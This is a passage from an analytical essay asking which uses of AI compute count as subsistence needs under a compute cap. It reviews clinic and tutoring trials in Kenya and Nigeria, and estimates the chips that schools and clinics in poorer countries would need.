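By analogy with subsistence emissions, subsistence compute is the least compute that can reasonably satisfy a vital interest. A clinic's AI assistant therefore qualifies only if it serves a vital interest such as health and there is no reasonable way to serve that interest with less compute. The second condition is demanding because some alternatives, such as a teacher, a nurse or a laminated card of treatment steps, use no compute.

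Energy passes the test about vital interests almost without argument, because its benefits, such as cooked food, are obvious without experiments. An AI assistant is harder to judge, because clinicians can use it every day and like it without treating their patients any better. It serves an interest in health only if it improves someone's health, so the case for subsistence compute depends on field trials.

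Good trials are scarce. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. The few trials from African clinics and schools therefore deserve close attention.

### Better notes, similar patients

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice but no medical degree. In January 2025 Penda introduced the current version of AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, at several points in each visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert blocks the screen until the officer has read it.

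*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without. Independent doctors who reviewed the visit records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of its authors work for Penda or OpenAI. A bigger limitation is that the independent doctors judged what clinicians had written down.

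A randomised trial in the same clinics then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the patients whose officer used the tool and 2.0 percent of the others.

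Those raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the group without AI. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per thousand patients with the tool, with a plausible range from thirteen fewer to one more. The result is null, though it leans towards a benefit. The tool didn't change how often officers gave antibiotics for fever, and it made no clear difference to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition, but expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better.

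The main problem seems to have been how officers used the model's advice rather than the advice itself, and a larger model would presumably not fix that. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter, and the experts thought the officer's choice to follow or ignore it was unjustified in 72 percent.

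A trial of this size can also miss rare events that matter greatly to a family. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events as rare as death or a hospital stay would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician named Njeri says she would have overlooked a child's possible heart defect without AI Consult. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show how often the tool helps, and cases where it made no difference are less likely to be reported.

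Penda already audits and reviews its clinicians' work, which may have left little for the tool to improve. If so, the tool should help more where care is worse. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The 21 community health workers in the study had much less training than a doctor, and doctors found an error in 64 percent of the plans the workers wrote unaided.

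Each of 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan, received a language model's comments on it and then revised it. The patient next saw a doctor, who took a fresh history and provided the actual treatment. Later the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. (A software error spoiled this blinding in the first weeks, so the doctors' ratings cover only about 450 patients.)

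The health workers said the tool helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54 percent, but the doctors saw almost no difference. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38 percent, while useless tests became a little more common. Health workers adopted about a third of the model's recommendations but were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

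Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to academic physicians who had never met them. They clearly preferred the AI-assisted plans, and the share in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower. Perhaps the academics knew more about long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure. But a language model may also make notes look better to a reader who has only the notes. That possibility should lower confidence in the 2025 results from Penda, which rest on the same kind of review. In the Kano study, nobody acted on the AI's advice, so it measures the plans but not, directly, patients' recovery.

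A clinical assistant serves a vital interest in the sense that it is meant to, but on this evidence it is unproven whether it helps much.

### The same job with less compute

Before it had a language model, Penda built decision trees into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. A decision tree is a fixed series of questions that leads to a recommendation, and it runs on any office computer or even on paper. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, with other quality work going on at the same time, adherence to clinical guidelines at Penda rose from 40 percent, the national baseline, to over 90 percent. The trees covered only some common conditions, and officers still made mistakes in taking histories and reaching diagnoses. A language model can comment on nearly any case, so a claim to subsistence compute has to rest on the cases the trees leave out.

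Even for those cases, a less powerful model may suit a clinic best. Penda chose GPT-4o over models that reason at length before answering, and therefore use more compute, because officers needed the advice before they finished with the patient. The tool also works with any general model, so Penda could switch to a cheaper one.

According to the World Bank, governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly rely on predictive AI, which estimates things such as flood risk or crop yields. These models usually need far less compute than conversational models.

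A doctor is the obvious alternative that uses no compute. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria, by Okeke (2023), in which adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved the quality of care and patients' outcomes. No AI tool in these trials has matched that. In Kano, only 2.6 percent of patients turned out to have malaria, but the doctors ordered malaria tests for 24 percent and the unaided health workers for 54 percent. The model's advice lowered the health workers' rate to 50 percent.

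A doctor costs much more than the model, though. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that running GPT-4o costs four cents per patient. Penda sees about a thousand patients a day, so the model would cost the whole network roughly $15,000 a year. That might pay for two or three more clinical officers (a guess about salaries) in a workforce of more than a hundred. If the tool does prevent five treatment failures per thousand patients, preventing each one costs about $8 in model fees. Patients in the AI group also spent 15 cents less on antibiotics, which is more than the model cost. These figures leave out the cost of building the tool, connecting it to the records and persuading officers to use it, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that the total cost might change the conclusion.

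If the ministry could get a doctor, the patients would have no complaint about losing the assistant. Shue's later position, that people have a right to subsistence itself, leads to the same conclusion. Applied to AI, it implies that people have a right to adequate care, and a claim to compute only where care depends on it.

### A tutor, or eighteen more hours of English

At least one study of AI in education has found an encouraging result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in mid-2024, students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, on topics from their English course. They had up to twelve ninety-minute sessions. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept students on task but did not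 teach.

A lottery among interested students decided who could attend. The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, a gain that would move an average student to roughly the 62nd percentile of the comparison group. The gain was 0.24 on English alone and 0.21 on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year. The median gain in trials of education programmes in poorer countries is 0.10.

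The result is less secure than it looks. Half of the students who lost the lottery and 36 percent of those who won never took the final test. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about the missing students. However, one school supplied a third of the winners, and without that school the overall gain drops to 0.16, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero.

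The main difficulty in using this result as evidence for subsistence compute is that the students who lost the lottery got nothing extra. The winners got a chatbot and up to eighteen additional hours of English in a supervised room, so some of the gain probably came from the hours. Measuring the AI's contribution would require comparing these sessions with the same sessions run with textbooks or with a teacher giving lessons.

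De Simone and colleagues estimate that $100 spent on the programme buys the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary schooling, which puts it among the cheapest known ways to improve learning. The chatbot was free to the schools, so the estimate presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running it. This matters if a cap makes compute expensive, because companies might withdraw free services first.

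Some alternatives to the chatbot use less compute. Adaptive software, which picks exercises to suit a pupil's level, raised scores in India by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months. The chatbot achieved about the same gain in English as the software did in Hindi, in a third of the time. Adaptive software often has a fee for each pupil, however, and someone has to write the exercises in advance. A method called Teaching at the Right Level groups children by what they can already do and sometimes uses volunteers as instructors. It has worked in India, Kenya, Ghana and Zambia but takes a lot of labour. De Simone and colleagues cite an estimate that countries in sub-Saharan Africa will need 21 percent more secondary teachers a year by 2040, so many pupils won't have a teacher free to tutor them.

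Other trials of AI tutors give mixed evidence on how much the results depend on the way students use them. In Ghana, pupils who spent an hour a week with a maths tutor on a messaging app gained 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, access to a language model could leave students worse off later if they relied on it too heavily, though prompts written to protect learning improved the results.

The case for the tutor also depends more than the case for the clinic on which interests count as vital. People don't die from a lack of English lessons, so on a survival-based view the tutor doesn't meet a vital need, however well it works. On a decency-based view, basic literacy is surely part of a minimally good life. Knowing how to use AI, which the Benin City test also measured, is probably not part of it yet.

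### When the clinic has no drugs

Sceptics object more generally that poor people seldom lack information. They say a lack of AI is not what keeps people unhealthy where something else is missing. A model that spots a tumour on a scan does little good in a district with no cancer drugs, and an assistant that recommends an emergency caesarean is no use without a surgeon, blood and electricity nearby. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Even the Benin City programme, which chose schools that already had computer labs, ran into power cuts and internet failures.

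Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, see almost no rigorous evidence that systems that forecast disease outbreaks improve the health of a population. Many preventable infections mainly affect small children in poverty, and a warning helps only if the health service has the means to respond. They conclude that spending on basic public health may do far more good.

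This is a strong argument about how to spend money, but a weaker one about need. Cooking fuel is useless without a pot and food, yet poor families still need fuel. The sceptic has shown that a clinic often needs other things before it needs compute, so a donor with a fixed budget should buy antibiotics first. A treaty council deciding whether to switch off a working assistant is in a different position, because switching it off would not provide anyone with antibiotics.

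The sceptic may also overstate how often the problem is access to care rather than its quality. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Some of them died because a drug was out of stock, but others presumably died because someone misjudged their illness, which is the sort of mistake an AI assistant is supposed to catch.

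Defenders of the assistant also point to places with no clinician. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per thousand people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Community health workers in Nigeria are meant to work under a nurse or doctor, but in some rural posts they are the main provider. The workers in Kano said that outside the study they would have referred 77 percent of their patients to a doctor. In a village without a doctor, a referral means a long journey or no treatment.

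Such a patient can need compute even if a doctor would be better, because the test is whether she has a reasonable alternative when she needs care, and training a doctor takes at least five years. A government may deserve blame for not having trained more doctors, but, as with the household and its coal stove, that doesn't change what the patient needs now.

Still, none of these trials tested the tool where it was the only help available, which is where the claim to need it is strongest. Penda has organised clinics and a system of supervision, and the Kano clinics had doctors on site. There is also some reason to doubt that the tool would work in the village, because a language model has only the information that the health worker has noticed and typed in. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small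 part of the gap between the health worker's plan and the doctor's.

### Which uses pass

Given the state of the evidence, any sorting of uses is provisional. The table applies both tests to some typical services as of 2026.

| Use of compute | Does it serve a vital interest? | Is there a reasonable alternative with less compute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading X-rays where there is no radiologist | Yes, if patients can get treatment | Often none | Passes |
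| Weather forecasts for farmers | Yes, through food | Conventional forecasts take more compute | Passes |
| Assistant for a health worker with no doctor in reach | Probably, but untested | Paper protocols for some conditions | Passes if it works |
| Assistant for trained staff in a well-run city clinic | No measured gain in patients' health | Decision trees, supervision | Fails so far |
| Tutor where teachers are scarce | Only on a decency-based view | Adaptive software or volunteers, in some places | Depends on the view |
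| Outbreak warnings that nobody can act on | No | Basic public health | Fails |
| Writing advertisements | No | None needed | Fails |

Reading X-rays is the strongest case because radiologists are so scarce. The World Bank reports that the global shortage is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries. A program that reads X-rays can also be much smaller than a chatbot, and it works from an image of the patient's lungs, so it doesn't depend on a health worker to notice and describe the problem.

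Weather forecasting passes the test because, unusually, AI uses less compute than the alternative. Conventional forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, and an AI model can produce a forecast with a small fraction of that compute. Poor countries don't yet get the full benefit. Mozaffari and colleagues cite research showing that a seven-day forecast in rich countries is more accurate than a one-day forecast in poor ones, partly because poor countries have fewer weather stations.

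Public administration is harder to classify. Tax offices in many countries use AI to answer questions and to choose whom to audit, which indirectly helps to fund clinics. But if indirect help counted, almost any office software would serve a vital interest, just as almost any industrial emission could be said to support somebody's wages. It seems better to ask whether people would fall below the minimum if the system stopped. Most tax offices could go back to forms and clerks. There is a stronger case for counting a system that decides who receives food aid as subsistence, provided that it finds the right people. However, the World Bank concludes from a trial in Bangladesh that algorithms based on mobile phone records are not yet a solution for finding them.

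### Compute can become a necessity

So far, hardly anyone needs a language model the way people need energy. If a government cut off heating fuel in January, some people would die before spring. If GPT-4o had gone offline in the middle of the Nairobi trial, the officers who used it would have worked like the officers who didn't, and the trial found no clear difference between the two groups' patients.

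Dependence can grow, however, and a system that people rebuild around a tool may no longer work without it. Suppose a health ministry finds that its AI assistant performs reasonably well. The ministry posts health workers with phones to 200 rural clinics where it had planned to send doctors, then cuts places at the medical school because it needs fewer graduates. Ten years later, the country lacks the doctors it might otherwise have trained. The clinics now depend on the assistant as a suburb without buses depends on cars, and patients would die without it.

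Skills can fade in the same way. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning may lose some of their own reasoning skill, although the evidence from Penda partly points the other way. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in the AI group that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged and so might come to need it less.

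Under Duus-Otterström's definition, only need at the time matters, so the rebuilt clinics' compute would count as subsistence compute even though the ministry could have avoided the dependence. This gives governments an incentive to neglect the training of doctors and teachers, because a country that does so gains a stronger claim to protected compute than one that funds the training. Companies that sell AI services also have a strong reason to encourage this neglect. Patients should not suffer for the ministry's choices, but those choices could still affect who pays. If governments agreed a cap soon, few clinics would have a strong claim to an exemption, because few would yet depend on what it restricts.

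### The harm done by a clinic

Energy use and compute use also differ in the harm they do to other people. Shue's distinction defends emitters who, like the hiker in the cabin, actually harm someone and may owe something for it.

A nurse who asks an already trained model about a rash adds almost nothing to the danger that AI caps target, though some inference does add to it, for example when models carry out AI research. If her use of compute harms no one, she owes no compensation, and the clinic doesn't need to prove that its need outweighs anybody else's safety. The case for permitting her to use the assistant is therefore stronger than the case for permitting subsistence emissions. The mixed results of the trials don't weaken it much, because people don't normally have to show that a harmless act is necessary before they may do it.

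But the same reasoning covers a horoscope app, which does no more than the clinic to bring about an uncontrollable system. If harmlessness justifies the permission, need is irrelevant, and a cap that targets only dangerous computing would restrict neither service. There is also much less reason to demand the *least* compute, because each additional tonne of emissions hurts someone, whereas nobody suffers if the nurse consults a model somewhat larger than she needs.

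Need matters again once a cap limits total compute, because the nurse and the horoscope app then compete for the same supply. It then makes sense to ask who needs the compute and whether a decision tree would work instead. The comparison with the climate is still incomplete, because a council that sets a chip quota can raise it, whereas no treaty can enlarge the atmosphere.

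## How much compute would basic services in a poorer country take?

Under a cap on total compute, clinics compete with horoscope apps for chips. How much this matters depends on the share that basic services need. If schools and clinics in poorer countries needed a hundredth of the world's chips, a council that sets quotas could reserve that share and few other users would notice, but if they needed a tenth, the council would face a hard choice. Nobody seems to have published an estimate. We can make a rough one for an imaginary country of 50 million people, using measurements for some of the inputs and guesses for the rest.

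### The formula

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words. The number of chips that a service needs is

chips = (users × tokens per user per day × peak factor) ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per chip)

The formula needs a peak factor because people don't spread their questions evenly over the 86,400 seconds in a day. If pupils do all their work in six hours, the rate in those hours is four times the daily average, and the ministry needs enough chips for the school day even though most of them will be idle at night.

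Suppose the country has 10 million pupils who each use 20,000 tokens a day, peak demand is four times the average, and a chip handles 5,000 tokens a second. The pupils use 200 billion tokens a day, so the schools need about 1,850 chips. For clinics, suppose that each of the country's 50 million people makes two visits a year and that each visit takes 10,000 tokens. That comes to a trillion tokens a year, so under the same assumptions the clinics need about 25 chips.

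Schools need over seventy times as many chips as clinics because a pupil uses the service every day and a patient twice a year. A tutor serves a vital interest only on the decency-based view, so nearly all of this compute counts as subsistence use only if one accepts that view. On the survival-based view, the country's minimum would be a few racks of equipment.

### Checking the inputs

The figure of 5,000 tokens a second per chip is realistic for recent chips running large models. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports an industry benchmark in which 288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. In the test that imitates a live service, they produced 1.56 million tokens a second, or 5,400 per chip. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the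 computing behind AI, models a rack of 72 slightly older GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights. It estimates 400,000 tokens a second for the rack, or about 5,600 per chip. Either rate would reduce the number of chips the schools need to about 1,700.

However, Epoch AI's figure counts only the tokens that the model writes, and is based on the model reading 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Reading a token takes much less chip time than writing one, because a model can process a whole passage at once but writes one token at a time, fetching its weights from memory at each step. If the pupil's 20,000 tokens include what the model reads (the lesson, the instructions and the conversation so far), only about 2,200 of them are answers, and the schools need about 185 chips instead of 1,850.

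That reading of the 20,000 tokens is more realistic. Answers of 2,200 tokens come to about 1,650 words, which seems right for a half-hour lesson, whereas 20,000 tokens of answers would be about 15,000 words a day. The programme in Benin City gave each pair of pupils up to three hours a week with the chatbot. At 20,000 tokens a day each, a pair would have more than 1,500 tokens for every minute of that time, enough for the chatbot to reread the earlier conversation and answer a question each minute. So 1,850 chips is a generous estimate.

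The clinics' 10,000 tokens per visit is also consistent with the only real figure available, from the Nairobi trial, where running GPT-4o cost four cents per patient. At that model's list price of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, four cents would buy, for example, 10,000 tokens read and 1,500 written.

The imaginary country's schools and clinics would use about 4,000 tokens a day per inhabitant, far less than the world average. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, or some 54,000 a day for every person on earth. Software generates much of this traffic, for example to produce the summaries above Google's search results. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, so the average employee used about as many as a thousand pupils would.

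### A share of the world's chips

Estimates of the world's chips use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, a GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the country's 1,877 chips equal about 4,700 H100s.

Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have roughly 3.8 billion people, or 76 times as many as the imaginary country. Under the same assumptions, they would need about 140,000 chips, or 360,000 H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and 12 to 16 million of those were probably running. The floor would therefore take just under 2 percent of the AI compute sold by then.

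The share has since shrunk. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held, the stock would be around 50 million by the end of 2026, and the floor would take less than 1 percent of it. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have an error range of about a factor of two, which doesn't change this conclusion.

OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly five times the compute needed to provide the floor for 3.8 billion people. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that it used roughly half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Even if that share had since fallen to a quarter, it would still exceed the floor. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it produces for Google in the third quarter of 2026, so the floor equals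 about two and a half weeks of those shipments.

Even if the world has plenty of chips, a ministry in a poorer country may have none, because the chips are concentrated elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving 18 percent for all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The United States also has 20,000 times as many secure internet servers per person as low-income countries, by the World Bank's count, which is a crude measure of computing infrastructure in general.

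China provides a check on the scale. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also adds up workloads. It finds that China's AI services (chatbots, video generation, surveillance and the algorithms that choose what people watch) need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. At the same rate per person, 50 million people would need about 8,500. The imaginary country's schools and clinics, averaged over the whole day, would use about 1,200, or a seventh as many.

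ChinaTalk also allows for chips that the formula leaves out, those held in reserve, in transit or not yet connected. It guesses that only about 20 percent of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, but says that this percentage is contested and that the final figure is very sensitive to it. The peak factor of 4 already assumes that the ministry's chips are idle three-quarters of the time, but a ministry would still need spares to replace broken chips.

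### How far the answer moves

The estimate of 1,850 chips for schools could change much more than its share of the world total might suggest. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps 10 million pupils and a peak factor of 4. The last column scales the number of chips up to 3.8 billion people and compares it with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

| Assumption changed | Chips for the schools | Share of world chips, for 3.8 billion people |
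|---|---|---|
| None | 1,850 | 1.8% |
| Most of the 20,000 tokens are read, not written | 185 | 0.2% |
| Small model at its best advertised speed | 150 | 0.1% |
| Large model, 25 tokens a second for each pupil | 660 | 0.6% |
| Large model, 200 tokens a second for each pupil | 21,400 | 20% |
| Voice, with five times as many tokens | 9,300 | 9% |
| Long reasoning, with ten times as many tokens | 18,500 | 18% |
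| Agent that works in 20 steps | 67,000 | 63% |

The small model is gpt-oss, which NVIDIA says can reach 60,000 tokens a second on one chip. That is a marketing figure for ideal conditions, so a ministry would probably get less.

The two rows on speed come from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, which measured how many tokens a chip reads and writes at different speeds. A chip serves many people in a batch, and a larger batch raises the chip's total output but slows each person's answer. A GB200 handled about 14,100 tokens a second in total when each user got 25 a second, but only 432 when each user got 200. Twenty-five tokens a second is over a thousand words a minute, several times faster than a teenager reads, so a school has no reason to pay for the higher speed.

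The multipliers for voice and reasoning are assumptions. Models that process sound directly use many more tokens for speech than for the same words in writing, and reasoning models generate long intermediate text before they answer. The same lesson also takes more tokens in a language such as Amharic than in English, because the software that splits text into tokens usually learns from mostly English text and breaks Amharic into smaller pieces.

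An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps and rereads the record of its work at each step. Agents often take 20 to 100 steps per task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk. Epoch AI calculates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips can write only 500 million tokens a second, instead of 20 billion, when a model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. The table assumes that each pupil's agent does one task a day in 20 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. Doing this for 3.8 billion people would have taken roughly all the chips running in the world at the end of 2025.

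The last row is probably too high, because an agent can keep what it has already read in memory and process only what is new. Still, the range from 0.1 to 63 percent comes almost entirely from the kind of service each pupil gets. A text tutor for every poor pupil would use a negligible share of the global chip supply, while an agent for each of them would be the world's largest AI project.

### The sixteen-chip limit

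Under the starting assumptions, the schools need about 290 times the sixteen H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. Even the lowest figure in the table is about 24 times the limit, so a national tutoring service would exceed it under any plausible assumptions. Its chips would have to be in a monitored facility at home or abroad.

Clinics are a closer call. Twenty-five GB200s are about 64 H100-equivalents, which is four times the limit. If most of the 10,000 tokens per visit are read and not written, the clinics need only two or three GB200s, and the assistant for a whole country could run in one unmonitored server room. (It would be sensible to have a second room in case of a power cut.)

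Counting in H100-equivalents also favours owners of new chips. Sixteen H100-equivalents could be sixteen H100s or six GB200s, but the GB200s are better at serving a large model because memory and the links between chips matter as well as arithmetic speed. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight H200s, an older chip with about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. When Epoch AI checked its model against a real system, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Even so, a ministry that received second-hand chips under a treaty quota could need several times as many as the H100-equivalent formula suggests.

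Countries would need fewer chips if they shared a data centre. A regional centre that served several time zones and ran other work at night might keep its chips busy 55 percent of the time, which is ChinaTalk's central guess for China's inference chips. The peak factor would then be about 1.8, and the schools' share would fall from 1,850 chips to about 840. The World Bank lists regional data centres among the ways that governments can widen access. Such a centre would need inspectors under the draft treaty, but inspecting it would be easier than inspecting a dozen national ones.

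### Needs that the formula leaves out

The formula covers only conversations. A health ministry also tracks outbreaks, a weather service makes forecasts, and somebody has to adapt the models to local languages.

Disease surveillance and weather forecasting add surprisingly little compute. Most AI systems for disease surveillance and early warning use methods such as random forests, which combine the answers of many simple decision trees, according to Mozaffari and colleagues. Such programs run on ordinary computers. Weather forecasting takes more, but Mozaffari and colleagues note that running an AI weather model takes far less compute than training one. Weather services usually run many slightly different forecasts to see how much they disagree. If each forecast took one chip two minutes, running fifty of them four times a day would occupy the chip for less than seven hours a day.

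Suppose the ministry did one fine-tuning run a year for each of ten languages, at the largest size the draft treaty allows. If each run took 73 days on sixteen H100s, the ten runs would need the equivalent of 32 H100s running all year, less than 1 percent of what the schools need. Collecting good text in those languages would almost certainly be harder than finding the chips.

The services would need little electricity too. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate the country's schools and clinics would need about 5 megawatts. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of running a GB200 at $2.21 an hour, so 1,877 of them would cost about $36 million a year, or $3.60 per pupil and half a cent per clinic visit. A ministry would surely pay more than a large cloud company does, and this figure excludes phones, connections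 and staff.

### Falling prices and growing use

All these numbers will be out of date soon. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task. The talk that Conffab summarises gives a drop of 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months. Some of this comes from better chips and some from software. NVIDIA says software changes cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120B on the same hardware from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens in two months.

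Use has grown even faster. The number of tokens processed has been rising about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to serve a given model to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Use per person is growing fastest among people who don't need to economise. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents' work used by OpenAI's own researchers had recently been doubling about every month.

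Whether a floor should shrink or grow over time depends on what it guarantees. If it guarantees a fixed service, such as checking a clinician's notes to the standard of the Nairobi tool in 2025, the number of chips needed could fall tenfold every year or two. If it guarantees a tutor comparable to the one a pupil in a rich country has, the number could rise from the amounts in the first rows of the table towards those in the last. A survival-based view supports guaranteeing the fixed service. It is less clear what a decency-based view supports, because what counts as a minimally good education partly depends on what other people get.

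Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, people who can pay will bid up the price of the best models, and everyday users will move to smaller and cheaper ones. It expects those users to lose little, because smaller models soon match what the best can do today. Under the research limits in Scher and colleagues' draft, smaller models would catch up more slowly, and a ministry that had to use a small model might have to keep using it.

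### How researchers measured the energy minimum

Energy researchers have studied the same kind of question for decades. In 1985 José Goldemberg and colleagues argued that a constant supply of one kilowatt per person could cover basic needs and much more. Later studies of "decent living energy" made the calculation more exact. *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy*, published in 2020 by Joel Millward-Hopkins, Julia Steinberger and colleagues, is among the best known.

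"Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy", a 2020 paper, lists what a decent life requires and sets a quantity for each item, including about 15 square metres of living space per person, 10 square metres of school building per pupil, 50 litres of clean water per person per day and a phone for everyone over ten. It then estimates the energy each item takes with the most efficient technology available, including the energy needed to make things and build houses, and adjusts for differences between countries such as climate. The total is about 15 gigajoules per person per year, or half a kilowatt of continuous use. At that level, the world in 2050 could live decently on roughly the energy it used in the 1960s, with three times as many people.

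The main weakness of the result is that the method assumes excellent buildings and efficient machines, and a family in a badly insulated house needs much more energy. The result also depends on the list, and people can reasonably disagree about whether 15 square metres is enough.

A similar estimate for compute would need a list of services, a quantity for each, and a standard that the model has to meet. The quantities could be minutes of tutoring a week or consultations per person per year. The standard is the hardest part because it requires finding the smallest model that, for example, gives safe advice about malaria in Hausa, and trials have so far tested one large model at a time. The estimate would also need measured token counts from working services, the extra tokens that some languages take, and a share of the compute used to train the models, as the energy studies include the energy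 used to build the house.

The minimum would be too low if it were set at the amount of AI poor people already use, though that would be easier to measure. Donner, in *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, writes that prepaid mobile users "dip and sip" to save data, and he expects that many people will have to use AI under the same kind of scarcity. The energy studies avoid this problem by starting from what people need rather than what they buy.

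Compute would add little to the energy needed for a decent life, which is about 500 watts per person. The 5 megawatts for the imaginary country's schools and clinics come to about a tenth of a watt per person, and the agents in the table's last row would add less than four watts.

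## Is training frontier models a luxury?

Basic AI services for the poorer half of the world would probably use one or two percent of all AI chips. The training runs that a cap would stop are far larger than anything a school or clinic does. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. That is 500 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to do that much computation.

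"Luxury" is a crude word that puts a frontier training run in the same class as a yacht, but it can mean precisely that the run fails the test for subsistence compute.

### Who pays and who needs the result

Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, supply much of the case for calling frontier training a luxury, though they don't use Shue's terms. A handful of corporations in a few countries build the frontier models, ultimately to sell more of their own products. Private investment in American AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, more than the yearly economic output of each of 134 countries. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge efforts to use frontier systems for drug discovery and climate forecasting, but they think the immediate benefits to society "remain uncertain".

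They also estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 in the United States released 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This part of the luxury claim applies directly to emissions, without an analogy. On the figures Shue cited in 1994, about 8,000 people in developing countries together emitted that much in a year.

The claim also requires that existing models can already meet the vital interests in question. Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many tests, is 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the model behind the clinic tool in Nairobi. It is 141 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 152 for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. Anyone may download the last two, so a ministry can already get a better model than the one used in the Nairobi trial, where the model's advice was not the main weakness.

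Other parts of the case for calling training a luxury are weaker. Much of ChatGPT's traffic comes from middle-income countries, so its users are not all rich, even if most of the paying ones probably are. Other people can also copy a trained model, unlike a yacht. If the weights become public, a clinic in Kano can use a model that a company in California or Hangzhou paid to train.

### What poorer countries inherit, and how soon

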